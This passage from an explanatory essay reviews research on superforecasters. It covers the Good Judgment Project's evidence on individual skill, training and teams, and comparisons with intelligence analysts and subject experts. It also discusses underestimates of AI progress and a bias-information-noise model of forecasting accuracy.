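A cleaner test of individual skill uses people who never became superforecasters. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers and colleagues waited until the first 25 questions had closed, when forecasters had tried an average of 15. They then compared the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters so far on the remaining 174 questions. The top 100 stayed ahead for the full two years.

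The average difference between the two groups was 0.54 standard deviations of the scores on a single question. A single score contains a lot of luck, which largely averages out over many questions, so people's long-run averages had a standard deviation of only 0.29 on the same scale. Measured against that smaller spread, the groups were nearly two standard deviations apart. A record on about 15 questions was enough to predict this gap.

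The study also reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.88. Alpha measures how consistently the same people do well across different questions, from near 0 if scores are all luck to 1 if consistency is perfect. If everyone's relative skill had stayed fixed, an alpha of 0.88 over the whole period would imply a correlation of about 0.79 between its two halves. The 0.65 in the book is lower, perhaps because people's skill or effort changed between years, although the two figures may also describe different groups.

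Mellers and colleagues sorted the questions by region, length and form of answer, and found that people who did well on one kind tended to do well on the others. In each case a single underlying factor accounted for much of the variation. These results count against the view, held by some sceptics, that the world is radically unpredictable and that accurate forecasters are people whose preconceptions happened to match events. For example, someone who always expects leaders to survive will forecast well in a year when few lose power. Such luck could last for two years, so persistence alone does not refute the sceptics. But there is no particular reason why an outlook that suits the eurozone crisis should also suit Latin America or China.

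Part of this consistency comes from people's circumstances, since many forecasters stayed in the same experimental condition for both years and those in teams kept that advantage. Training and teamwork together had a correlation of 0.34 with accuracy, which explains only about 12% of the variation between people. The sample also includes only people who stayed for both years, so it shows little about the many volunteers who dropped out.

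### Effort, updating and choice of questions

Superforecasters also worked harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question in the second year, against 1.6 for people in ordinary teams and 1.4 for people working alone. The tournament scored forecasts daily, which rewarded updating, and neglecting a forecast could worsen a person's score. When GJP's forecasters gave an outcome a 100% chance in the first fifth of a question's open period, they were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the final fifth.

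Frequent updating cannot explain the whole lead, however. Superforecasters were already 0.15 ahead of trained teams in the first week, when forecasts had had little time to become outdated. The study of the 743 ordinary forecasters supports this. When Mellers and colleagues scored only the first forecasts on each question, the benefit of frequent updating disappeared, as expected, but the other predictors of accuracy still mattered. When they scored only the last forecasts, updating mattered more than before.

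It is also unclear how much updating itself improves accuracy. People who know more about politics may enjoy forecasting more and so update more often. One participant in the forum discussion *Are “superforecasters” a real phenomenon?* compares this to online games, where players who spend more may win more, but paying people to spend would distort that relationship. Similarly, requiring careless forecasters to update more often might not make their forecasts any better.

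People can also revise too much. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes a test by the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, which compares how far a forecast moves with how uncertain it was at the start. For an ideal forecaster who starts at probability p, the squared movements up to the final outcome should add up to p(1 − p) on average, which is 0.25 for a forecast that starts at 50%. If a forecaster goes from 50% to 80%, then 40%, then 90%, and the event happens, the total is 0.51. Real news can justify a total that high on one question, but a forecaster who averages that much over many questions is revising too much.

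Augenblick and Rabin found that most GJP forecasters consistently revised their probabilities too much. Their test can detect avoidable error without a better forecaster for comparison and without knowledge of the best available probability, so the result is strong evidence that typical forecasters were below the ceiling. The finding is about most forecasters, though, and does not single out the superforecasters.

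Choice of questions is a weaker explanation. Forecasters had to answer at least 25 questions a year to be paid but could skip the rest, so someone could have improved a raw score by choosing easy ones. The researchers therefore compared each person's score on a question with other people's scores on the same question. This removes the benefit of choosing easy questions, but not of choosing subjects one knows well. Superforecasters had less room to do that, because they answered an average of 95 of the 114 questions in the second year, compared with 61 for people in ordinary teams.

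These explanations matter more for the claim about elite teams than for the claim about typical people. If superforecasters won mainly by working harder, ordinary volunteers could still have avoided the errors they made through inattention. But in that case the best teams might also improve by putting in more hours, or they might already have reached the point where another hour adds nothing. Comparing them with less diligent people cannot show which is true.

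### What accurate forecasters had in common

According to *Superforecasters*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the 2015 paper, the paper's central question is whether superforecasters are different kinds of people or just do different things. The paper concludes that it is a mix of both, and attributes their performance to their abilities and thinking styles, their skill at the particular task, their motivation, and their working environment.

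The most detailed published correlations come from the study of the 743 ordinary forecasters. Lower Brier scores are better, so a negative correlation means that people who scored higher on a measure tended to be more accurate.

| Measure | Correlation with Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Forecasts made per question | −0.49 |
| Time spent before forecasting | −0.30 |
| Being in a team | −0.30 |
| Spotting patterns in shapes (Raven's matrices) | −0.23 |
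| Political knowledge, second-year test | −0.20 |
| Training in probability | −0.17 |
| Resisting obvious but wrong answers (Cognitive Reflection Test) | −0.15 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.10 |
| Number of questions answered | 0.07 |

Raven's matrices are a common measure of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Actively open-minded thinking is a person's self-reported willingness to look for evidence against their own view. In his 2005 book, Tetlock found that "foxes", who draw on many ideas, were less overconfident than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. In this study, how fox-like people rated themselves had no clear relation to their accuracy. The rating came from a single question, so this is weak evidence against the earlier finding.

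The correlations with test scores are small partly because the volunteers were so alike. They averaged 2.10 out of 3 on the Cognitive Reflection Test, close to the MIT student average of 2.18. Their Raven's scores were well above those of first-year students at the University of Toronto. A maths test was too easy to separate them, since at least 86% answered each of the three questions correctly. Intelligence would probably predict accuracy better among the general public.

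Intelligence also mattered less as the tournament went on. The correlation between Raven's scores and Brier scores weakened from −0.22 on the first 50 questions to −0.10 on the last 50. This is consistent with Mellers and colleagues' earlier proposal that practice might reduce differences between forecasters. The groups of early leaders and early stragglers remained apart to the end, so even if the weaker correlation was an early sign of people converging on a limit, the stragglers had not reached it.

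Readers of Tetlock and Gardner's book differ on what matters most. Alexander summarizes the most important factor as a real understanding of logic and probability. He notes that many superforecasters have doctorates in maths, though they tend to say they do not explicitly use numbers when forecasting. A review on Econlib (2015) quotes the book's claim that "perpetual beta", a commitment to updating one's beliefs and improving oneself, is roughly three times as powerful a predictor as intelligence.

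The published correlations support ranking commitment to self-improvement above intelligence as a predictor of results, but they don't support the exact ratio. The absolute correlation was 0.49 for forecasts per question and 0.22 for a combined intelligence score, so the first is a little over twice as large, or about five times as large in terms of variation explained. The number of forecasts is also only a rough measure of commitment to self-improvement. Updating forecasts is part of the job, so its link to results is less surprising than the link between results and an hour of puzzles done beforehand.

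When Mellers and colleagues combined measures of ability, thinking style, working conditions and behaviour, the correlation with accuracy rose to 0.64. Their model thus explained about 41% of the variation between people, and would explain somewhat less on new data because they fitted it to these same forecasters. An alpha of 0.88 implies that most of the variation was stable, so the tests and activity logs left roughly half of the lasting difference between good and bad forecasters unexplained.

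### Later work on finding good forecasters

Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed more than 40 measures of forecasting skill from over 20 papers and sorted them into five kinds. The kinds, roughly from most to least predictive of accuracy, are past accuracy, closeness to the crowd's consensus, behaviour such as updating, psychological tests, and expertise, which includes qualifications and self-rated knowledge.

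A record of accuracy takes time to build, however. GJP's approach needed thousands of volunteers and a hundred or more questions that would resolve within about nine months. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), Himmelstein, Atanasov and their colleague David Budescu studied how to improve on this with fewer people and questions. Psychological tests again predicted accuracy in the later IARPA tournament they examined, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. Organisers can use such tests to start identifying accurate forecasters before anyone has made a forecast.

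The same researchers also used item response theory, a method that testing companies use to score exams. An easy maths problem can separate two weak students but not a good student from an excellent one, because both will solve it. The method simultaneously estimates how informative each question is and how able each person is. It can also adjust for when people make their forecasts. Simpler comparisons can make someone who joins a question late, when much of the news is already out, look more skilled than someone who committed early. Skill still shows up after this adjustment.

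The same skilled forecasters also do not always win. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* mentions a later tournament, CSET Foretell, in which one team's relative Brier score was four times better than that of the official "top forecaster" team. A relative score measures how far a team beats the other participants, so a fourfold difference may be small in absolute terms, and a single tournament involves a good deal of luck. Still, the top forecasters from one tournament do not necessarily set the upper limit of what people can do in another.

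Measures based on the consensus can identify good forecasters quickly. A crowd is usually more accurate than most of its members, so people whose independent forecasts fall near the crowd's tend to be good. But these measures would be a bad way to find the first person to pass a supposed human limit, because someone much more accurate than the crowd would often disagree with it and score poorly until events proved them right.

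Even past accuracy has a related problem. Atanasov and Himmelstein define skill as consistently strong *relative* performance, and the usual measure is

standardized score = (forecaster's Brier score − group average) ÷ group's standard deviation

Subtracting the group's average score adjusts for hard questions, which is why researchers do it. But if a question carries 0.10 of irreducible error on the 0–2 scale, that error adds 0.10 to both everyone's expected score and the expected group average, so the subtraction removes it. A forecaster can therefore be one standard deviation better than the group every year, whether the best possible score is zero or just below their own.

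The superforecasters' lasting lead therefore shows that typical forecasters had not reached the ceiling. Raw scores are more useful for judging whether the superforecasters had reached it, because they limit how much improvement was possible. In the last week of a question, superforecasters scored 0.07, so even perfect foresight would have improved their score by only 0.07. In the first week they scored 0.25, about the score of a calibrated forecaster who is typically 85% confident. If the evidence available then justified no more than 85% confidence, they were at the limit. If it justified 95%, the best possible score was about 0.10, and they could still have improved by about as much as their lead over the trained teams.

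## Comparisons with intelligence analysts and subject experts

Beating intelligence analysts would be a greater achievement than beating volunteers, because analysts forecast for a living and can read secret material. Journalists and researchers have often said that superforecasters beat analysts by about 30%.

### Where the 30% figure came from

The columnist David Ignatius appears to have been the first to report that the Good Judgment Project's top forecasters had performed about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts. He cited an unnamed participant in the project, gave no scores, and did not explain how the comparison was made. The figure appeared in *More Chatter Than Needed*, his column in *The Washington Post* on 1 November 2013. The column was about electronic surveillance by the US National Security Agency, and he used the figure to argue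 that collecting more secrets does not guarantee better judgment.

The claim soon spread. The Washington Times (2014), repeating an NPR report, said that the top 1% of forecasters had been 30% more accurate than people with classified information. A few months later, Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, cited Ignatius's column as reporting that methods from a $5 million-a-year tournament had beaten an intelligence community with a budget of well over $5 billion. But Ignatius's source was a participant in their own project, so the citation added no independent evidence. Outsiders could not check the claim either, because although GJP has released its own forecasts, much of the information about the analysts' performance is classified.

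Later writers usually support the figure with an unpublished 2015 study by Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA, and his colleagues. The study's questions ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, in *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community*, note that fewer than 20% of them had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so the study's results can't have been his source. The two work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of GJP. They suggest that Ignatius may have seen results from the tournament's second year.

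### What Goldstein's study compared

Goldstein's team took the analysts' forecasts from the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, an internal market with thousands of participants, several hundred of them regular users. The study covered 139 of the 161 questions that GJP's forecasters answered in the tournament's third year. The analysts' market averaged a Brier score of 0.23 and GJP's best method averaged 0.15 (presumably on the tournament's 0–2 scale), so GJP's error was 34.7% lower.

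The 0.15 came from All Surveys Logit, a formula that combined the latest forecasts of ordinary volunteers and superforecasters, so it does not measure superforecasters alone. The formula gave more weight to people with good records, relevant expertise and promising psychological test results, then moved the combined forecast away from 50%. Good Judgment has confirmed that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler say that no data exist on whether any individual superforecaster beat any individual analyst. Even so, Mellers and colleagues wrote in a 2017 paper that Goldstein had found that superforecasters outperformed analysts by roughly 30%.

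Goldstein's team also chose this formula after seeing the results of about 20 methods. Its top score was probably due partly to luck, which would exaggerate its lead. The team replied that several other GJP methods came within 2% of it, so the exaggeration is likely to be small.

Good Judgment offers an indirect comparison instead. Superforecasters had their own prediction market in the fourth year, and the company's chief data scientist found no statistically significant difference between its accuracy and that of All Surveys Logit on the same questions. If the third-year result still held, a market of superforecasters would have beaten a market of analysts by about a third. In a seminar that Kokotajlo quotes, Tetlock made a similar argument, putting GJP's lead over the analysts' market at "25 or 30 percent" and superforecasters' lead over GJP's own market at about the same. Both arguments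 make a real lead for superforecasters plausible, but they combine results from separate comparisons, and the lack of a statistically significant difference between two methods does not prove that they are equally accurate.

### How much of the gap came from aggregation

Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, of the research consultancy Arb, reviewed the evidence in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* and found that GJP's ordinary prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market. A plain average of GJP's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. Depending on how GJP combined their forecasts, the volunteers were behind, roughly level or well ahead. In IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), Leech and Yagudin put the volunteers' advantage in a fair comparison at 10%, which was not statistically significant.

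Leech and Yagudin reason that GJP's market and All Surveys Logit drew on roughly the same people, so most of the difference in their results must come from how the forecasts were aggregated. Applying the All Surveys Logit formula to the analysts' forecasts might have closed much of the 34.7% gap. The argument is good, but nobody has published such a test, and Leech and Yagudin say only that aggregation is likely to explain part of the gap.

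Other explanations are possible. Only people with security clearance could use the analysts' market, and a market with few active traders is slow to correct a bad price. Analysts may also give secret information too much weight because it is secret. We also do not know how much the market's prices reflected subject expertise, since a specialist on the Horn of Africa could have been trading on questions about the price of the rouble.

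The scoring may also have helped GJP a little. A question such as "Will the president resign by June?" closes as soon as the president resigns. If that happens early, the average daily score covers only a few days, so each of those days counts for more. Forecasters can therefore improve their expected score by giving a probability slightly higher than they believe. Goldstein's team compared everyone by this average, but only GJP's volunteers had a reason to adapt to it, because traders in the two markets earned points under a different rule.

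The study does show that the analysts' market was below its ceiling. Analysts could read everything the volunteers could, and extra information cannot raise the lowest achievable error. Luck aside, the market could therefore have reduced its error by at least the gap of 0.08. But the analysts may have read the evidence well, and the market may have lost accuracy when it combined their views. As in the comparison between superforecasters and volunteers, it is unknown how much the more accurate group could have improved.

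The comparison also does not isolate the value of secret information, because the two groups differed in much besides their access to it. Secret information seems to have helped before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. IFP recounts that US intelligence called the risk of invasion "notable" from early December 2021 and later "very high", while Metaculus users did not put it above 50% until mid-February. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment concedes in Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’* that the company's forecasts add little when leaders base decisions on classified data. On such questions, people without clearance cannot reduce their error as far as analysts can, however skilled they are.

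### How accurate analysts' forecasts are

Most intelligence reports express uncertainty in words, which makes them hard to score. But in one division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, the 15 analysts, who covered the Middle East and Africa, attached numerical probabilities to most of their forecasts in internal versions of their reports. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 of these forecasts from 2005 to 2011.

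The analysts' average Brier score was 0.074 on the 0–1 scale, or 0.148 on the 0–2 scale, and they were on the right side of 50% for 94% of the forecasts. The standard breakdown of the score gives a calibration error of 0.016, discrimination of 0.182 and variability of 0.240. Discrimination was 76% of variability, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in Tetlock's 2005 book. The 76% partly reflects how the analysts phrased their forecasts, since rewording a question can change both discrimination and variability. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, whereas Tetlock had found no benefit from experience.

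The score depends somewhat on which forecasts count. Mandel and Barnes left out about 20% of the numerical forecasts because it was unclear whether the event had happened. When they included these with partial outcomes, the average worsened to 0.090. In a separate check, they added forecasts worded too vaguely to be given a number, treated them as 50%, and got 0.097, which, like 0.090, is still a good score.

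The analysts were also too cautious, and the correction for this gives a direct estimate of avoidable error. Mandel and Barnes replaced each probability f with

t = fᵃ ÷ (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

and found that a = 2.2 gave the best calibration. This turns a forecast of 75% into about 92%, and one of 25% into about 8%. Calibration error fell from 0.016 to 0.002, while discrimination stayed the same because the formula keeps the forecasts in the same groups. The Brier score would therefore have fallen from 0.074 to about 0.060. The analysts could have removed nearly a fifth of their error without learning anything new about the Middle East or Africa. The gain on new forecasts would probably be smaller, since Mandel and Barnes fitted the formula to the forecasts they tested it on.

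Tetlock and Mellers report that the Canadian Brier scores were similar to those of GJP's best teams over similar periods, but they doubt that the questions were equally hard. More than half of the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which requires being nearly certain and right. One forecast, for example, was that two countries were very unlikely to start an offensive war within six months. They compare this to forecasting the weather in Phoenix, where it changes little, instead of St Louis. The IARPA tournament that GJP won had avoided questions with obvious answers, so an equal score there probably took more skill.

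In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes tested whether easy topics explained the result. They examined 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013 of them after translating phrases such as "likely" into numbers. The analysts were again well calibrated, apart from some underconfidence, and they were as accurate on the reports' most authoritative judgments as on the rest. Trivial forecasts are therefore unlikely to have inflated the average, though the judgments may still have been easier than the tournament's questions.

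Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, compared the two methods on the same questions within the US intelligence community. They took 99 forecasts from 41 analysis reports and posted them on the community's internal prediction market. Because the reports contained no numbers, five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities the writers had in mind. The market was significantly more accurate than these estimates.

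But the readers had stated their own forecasts before they interpreted the reports. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, found that these personal forecasts were as accurate as the market. The readers' average scores for the reports ranged from 0.145 to 0.362 and had a correlation of 0.98 with the scores of their own forecasts. Vague reports therefore looked more accurate when better forecasters interpreted them. Lehner and Stastny disputed Mandel's criticism, but with only five readers it is hard to separate the quality of the reports from the skill of their readers.

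### Experts in other fields

Tetlock's 2005 study is evidence that narrow specialization adds little to political forecasts, but it is often cited as showing that informed amateurs match experts. Leech checked the book and found that the "dilettantes" who matched the specialists were themselves experts with doctorates, forecasting outside their own area. Undergraduates did far worse, so the study doesn't show that expertise in general adds little.

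Few studies have compared skilled generalists with experts directly. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* reviews these studies, and in the best one it identifies, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. The review found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%. The forecasting company Hypermind also tracked both groups on 217 questions about infectious disease, and experienced forecasters were 3% better than the expert average. IFP notes that this may understate the usual difference because these experts had volunteered to forecast. Leech and Yagudin suspect that the best forecasters have an advantage of 10% or more over experts without training in probability.

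People who were both experts and experienced forecasters did best in the Hypermind project. If their lead was more than luck, neither the generalists nor the other experts had reached the limit of accuracy on those questions. But the generalists were not a team of superforecasters, and such a team might have learned enough about disease to catch up.

### Underestimates of AI progress

Superforecasters have predicted AI progress noticeably less accurately than experts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts predicted developments in fields including AI, nuclear weapons and disease. By 2025 the institute could score four of the questions on AI progress. Three were about how well AI systems would do on standard tests, and the fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International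 Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while experts had given them 24.6%. Both groups had expected slower progress. Across all the resolved questions, however, the institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups.

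Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. AI went on to solve one, so Alexander counts the forecast as a failure.

A 5% forecast scores 0.90 on the 0–1 scale when the event happens, but one such miss is weak evidence about skill, because events with a true probability of 5% happen one time in 20. A run of errors in the same direction is more informative, because a forecaster who uses all the available information should not make errors that others can predict. If past forecasts of AI progress have usually been too low, forecasters could use that public record to raise their next forecast.

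For example, if forecasters kept giving 10% to advances that happen 30% of the time, raising every forecast to 30% would improve their expected score by 0.04 on the 0–1 scale, even if they still could not tell which advances would happen. Like Augenblick and Rabin's test for excessive revision, this method does not require comparison with a better forecaster, so it can show room for improvement even in the best forecasters.

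The tournament's four questions are weaker evidence of such a pattern than they look. Everyone answered them in the same year, and the unexpectedly rapid improvement of language models affected them all, so they may amount to little more than one miss. The experts' higher probabilities are stronger evidence, because they suggest that public information in 2022 supported a forecast of faster progress than the superforecasters expected. The 5% forecast also came after several years of visible underestimates, so the forecasters had less excuse for repeating the error.

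Critics may have picked AI after seeing the results. Suppose forecasters answer five questions in each of 30 fields, and events are equally likely to move faster or slower than they expect. The chance that they underestimate the pace on all five questions in a given field is 1 in 32, so this will probably happen in about one of the 30 fields by luck. A list of failed AI forecasts, like the one by Benjamin Todd that Alexander cites, cannot rule out luck unless it also counts the successes. Alexander notes that some experts do not think there is a problem.

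Luck is a less convincing explanation if the underestimates continue after people have pointed them out, as Alexander says they have. A fair test would choose a set of AI questions in advance, raise the forecasters' probabilities by an amount based on earlier misses, and check whether the adjusted forecasts scored better. Even a clear improvement would show room to improve only in forecasting AI, where progress has been unusually fast and past rates of change have been a poor guide. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction concerns geopolitical events such as elections, and superforecasters could be close to the limit there while still making large, avoidable errors about AI.

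## Experiments on training, teams and grouping the best forecasters

Superforecasters differed from ordinary volunteers in talent, effort and working conditions, so their lead doesn't show how much each mattered. GJP could answer part of that question because it randomly assigned its other volunteers to different conditions. A reliable gap between two of these groups suggests that the worse one made avoidable errors.

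### The design of the trials

The first year's twelve conditions combined three kinds of training (none, a module on probability or a module on scenarios) with four ways of working (alone, seeing the crowd's forecasts, in a team of up to 25 or in a prediction market). In their 2014 paper, Mellers and colleagues analyse the nine conditions without markets, which averaged 177 people each.

In the second year, GJP dropped scenario training and the condition in which people saw the crowd's forecasts. That left four conditions outside the markets, each with slightly more than 200 people. Teams had at most 15 members. GJP randomly reassigned volunteers from the dropped conditions to the remaining ones, so some "untrained" forecasters had taken the scenario module a year earlier. This would make training look less useful than it was. About 7% of people left in the first year and 3% in the second,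 too few to distort the comparisons much.

Team members could post news, reasons and criticism on a shared website. GJP also taught them how to explain forecasts, criticize each other constructively and insist on good evidence, and leader boards showed them how their team was doing against others. The trials therefore measure the combined effect of all these features rather than the effect of conversation alone.

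### What the training taught

The probability module took about 45 minutes and included comprehension questions. It taught forecasters to start with a comparison class, meaning a set of similar past events, and ask how often the outcome had occurred. If they found several estimates from polls, models or experts, they were to average them. The module also taught them to avoid overconfidence and not to look only for evidence that supported their view. The scenario module taught people to imagine more possible futures, draw decision trees and check that the probabilities of competing outcomes did not add up to more than 100%.

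*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates comparison classes with the mistaken US judgment before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. By the paper's count, about 13% of all countries and about 17% of Middle Eastern countries had such weapons. A forecaster who followed the module would have started near 17% and then asked whether the evidence about Iraq was strong enough to justify near certainty. Chang, Chen and colleagues found no sign that the intelligence assessments had discussed such a starting point.

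### Effects in the first two years

The first-year scores below use the 0–2 scale and cover questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Condition in the first year | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone, untrained | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, scenario training | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Seeing the crowd, untrained | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
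| Seeing the crowd, scenario training | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Seeing the crowd, probability training | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Team, untrained | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Team, scenario training | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Probability training helped people working alone about twice as much in the first week as in the last. Being in a team helped more later on, improving untrained people's scores by 0.02 in the first week and 0.09 in the last. This makes sense if training gives people a better starting point while team-mates help them notice and interpret news. Both effects remained after Mellers and colleagues allowed for how early people made their first forecast and how often they updated it.

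Untrained people gained only 0.01 or 0.02 from seeing the crowd's forecasts. That is surprisingly little, since the crowd's average was better than their own forecasts and they could simply have copied it. Mostly failing to use it was a basic, avoidable error. People with probability training gained up to 0.06, perhaps because the module had told them to average estimates.

The statistical tests probably overstate how certain the team effect is, because they treat each person as a separate observation. There were only about 20 teams in the first year, and members of a team shared news and mistakes. It is more reassuring that teams beat people working alone in all four years, as Mellers and colleagues report in their 2019 chapter. Tetlock and Gardner's book, as quoted by Kokotajlo, puts the average advantage at 23%. Within teams, people who commented more were more accurate, but they chose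 how much to comment, so this correlation may just mean that keen people both comment more and forecast better.

In the second year, the benefits of training and teams overlapped. Untrained people working alone were much less accurate than everyone else, and someone who already had training or a team gained less from adding the other. Superforecasters still had less than half the error of the trained teams in the last week of a question, so the overlap probably wasn't an early sign of a limit. The overlap was also small in the first year, when the two benefits roughly added up.

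### Whether the training effect lasted

Chang and colleagues followed the training trial through all four years. They included only people who worked alone and tried more than 30 questions in a year, which left 97 to 205 people in each group. The scores are again on the 0–2 scale.

| Year | Untrained | Trained | Reported improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, probability module | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
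| 1, scenario module | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

Training helped every year, but it helped less in the last two, even though GJP had expanded the module to cover political reasoning, such as identifying the most powerful actors and what they want. The groups were small enough that luck could explain much of the difference. In the third year, GJP also took in volunteers from other teams in the tournament, who may already have learned similar lessons. Training improved newcomers' scores by only 3% that year, compared with 9% for returning volunteers.

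Collins points out in *Better forecasting* that the project gave up to an hour of training in each of the four years, so the results do not show that one lesson lasted four years. But the effect did last through each season of roughly nine months, and trained forecasters were still ahead at the end of every one. That is a long time for such a short course to matter, especially since Collins considers the evidence that training can overcome people's biases generally thin.

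Returning volunteers were not significantly more accurate than new ones, and in the third year untrained returners scored 0.36, worse than the 0.33 of untrained newcomers. Some of the newcomers had forecast for rival teams and so were not really beginners, which means the comparison does not establish that ordinary forecasters stop improving after a season.

A narrower kind of practice, forecasting the same question repeatedly, was associated with better accuracy in the first three years. Trained people also did more of it, making 1.58 forecasts per question against 1.35 for untrained people in the first year, and 4.27 against 1.90 in the third. Chang and colleagues estimated that this extra practice accounted for 0.02 standard deviations of a total training effect of about 0.1 in the first and third years, and found no significant contribution in the other two. Most of the benefit therefore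 seems to have come directly from better reasoning, though practice was not randomly assigned. Practice also did not make the training more effective.

In the first year, scenario training helped people with high scores on reasoning tests less than it helped others. Chang and colleagues attribute this to a likely "accuracy ceiling" among the most skilled trained forecasters. A simpler explanation is that able people already knew much of what the training taught. The pattern was not significant in any later year. If there was a ceiling, it was probably a limit on what people can do alone after an hour's training, since trained teams did considerably better on the same questions.

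Chang and colleagues propose giving superforecasters more advanced training to see whether it would raise the upper limit further. This would test the ceiling much better than the existing trials do. Those trials show that an hour's instruction could remove around a tenth of ordinary volunteers' error, but they provide little evidence about people who have already mastered the material.

### Why the evidence on elite teams is weaker

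Superforecasters' lead over trained teams was larger than the gain from either training or working in an ordinary team. Satopää and colleagues compared forecasts made 30 days before questions resolved. On the 0–1 scale, trained people scored 0.19 alone and 0.14 in ordinary teams, while superforecasters in elite teams scored 0.08. But GJP assigned people to ordinary teams at random, whereas superforecasters earned their places, so the 0.06 difference combines their ability with any benefit of grouping them together.

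GJP had reason to expect that grouping would help, because research on schools suggests that pupils, especially strong ones, learn faster among others of similar ability. Superforecasters' effort rose sharply after GJP put them together, a change Mellers and colleagues compared to a "steroid injection". In the 2019 chapter, they suggest that members worked harder because they did not want to let their team-mates down. Superforecasters' scores did not regress to the mean, which also points to a real benefit from grouping.

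None of this shows how much grouping the best forecasters helped. To measure that, GJP could have put a random half of its 120 best forecasters in elite teams and spread the rest among ordinary ones. But it was trying to win a contest, and leaving half of its best people in ordinary teams might have made its forecasts less accurate. If grouping caused most of the gain, even the best individuals had been well below their limit without such team-mates. If selection explains nearly all of it, the elite teams' results add nothing to the evidence already provided by the gap between superforecasters and other volunteers.

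### Bias, noise and information

A forecaster can improve by making fewer mistakes with the same evidence or by finding better evidence. The difference matters for a ceiling, because mistakes can only fall to zero. Satopää and colleagues built a statistical model called BIN that estimates how much of a gain in accuracy comes from less *bias*, more *information* and less *noise*.

Their coin-toss example, in which a forecaster gives the probability of two heads, illustrates information, noise and bias. Seeing the first toss gives the forecaster information, and reacting to an irrelevant toss adds noise. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time is biased, and says 36% in every round instead of 25%. In politics, bias might mean always overestimating the chance that a government will fall, and noise might mean changing a forecast after a speech that turns out to be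 irrelevant.

The model assumes that every event depends on the total T of all relevant signals, past and future. The event happens if T is above zero. Each forecaster forms an impression Z of that total, and

bias = average of Z − average of T

information = covariance of Z and T

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and T

Covariance measures how much two quantities move together. Since T has a variance of 1, information ranges from 0, for someone who knows nothing, to 1, for someone who knows everything, including the future. Noise is the variation in a forecaster's impression that is unrelated to the outcome. The model assumes that people are unaware of their own bias and noise, because otherwise they would correct for them and neither would appear in their forecasts.

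Noise in this sense includes overconfidence, because random movement pushes forecasts too close to 0% or 100%. So some of this noise is calibration error, which a simple formula can correct.

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to GJP's yes/no questions that stayed open for at most 180 days. They reworded the answers so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. Such changes occurred on about a fifth of the questions. The table shows the model's estimates of the gains 30 days before resolution, as percentages of the comparison group's error.

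| Comparison | Brier score, 0–1 scale | From less bias | From more information | From less noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training people who work alone | 0.21 to 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training people in teams | 0.18 to 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Putting untrained people in teams | 0.22 to 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 0.19 to 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
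| Superforecasters against trained teams | 0.14 to 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

Lower noise accounts for more than 80% of the gain from training, about half of the gain from teams and half of superforecasters' lead over trained teams. Information accounts for at most about a fifth of the gain. The value of removing noise depends on how much bias and information a forecaster has, so the researchers changed the three in every possible order and averaged the results.

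GJP had designed the training to reduce bias, but it barely did. Satopää and colleagues suspect that it taught people to turn vague hunches into numbers more consistently. For instance, 95% means odds of 19 to 1, compared with only 9 to 1 for 90%. They also conclude that superforecasters owe their success more to discipline than to unusually clever readings of the news.

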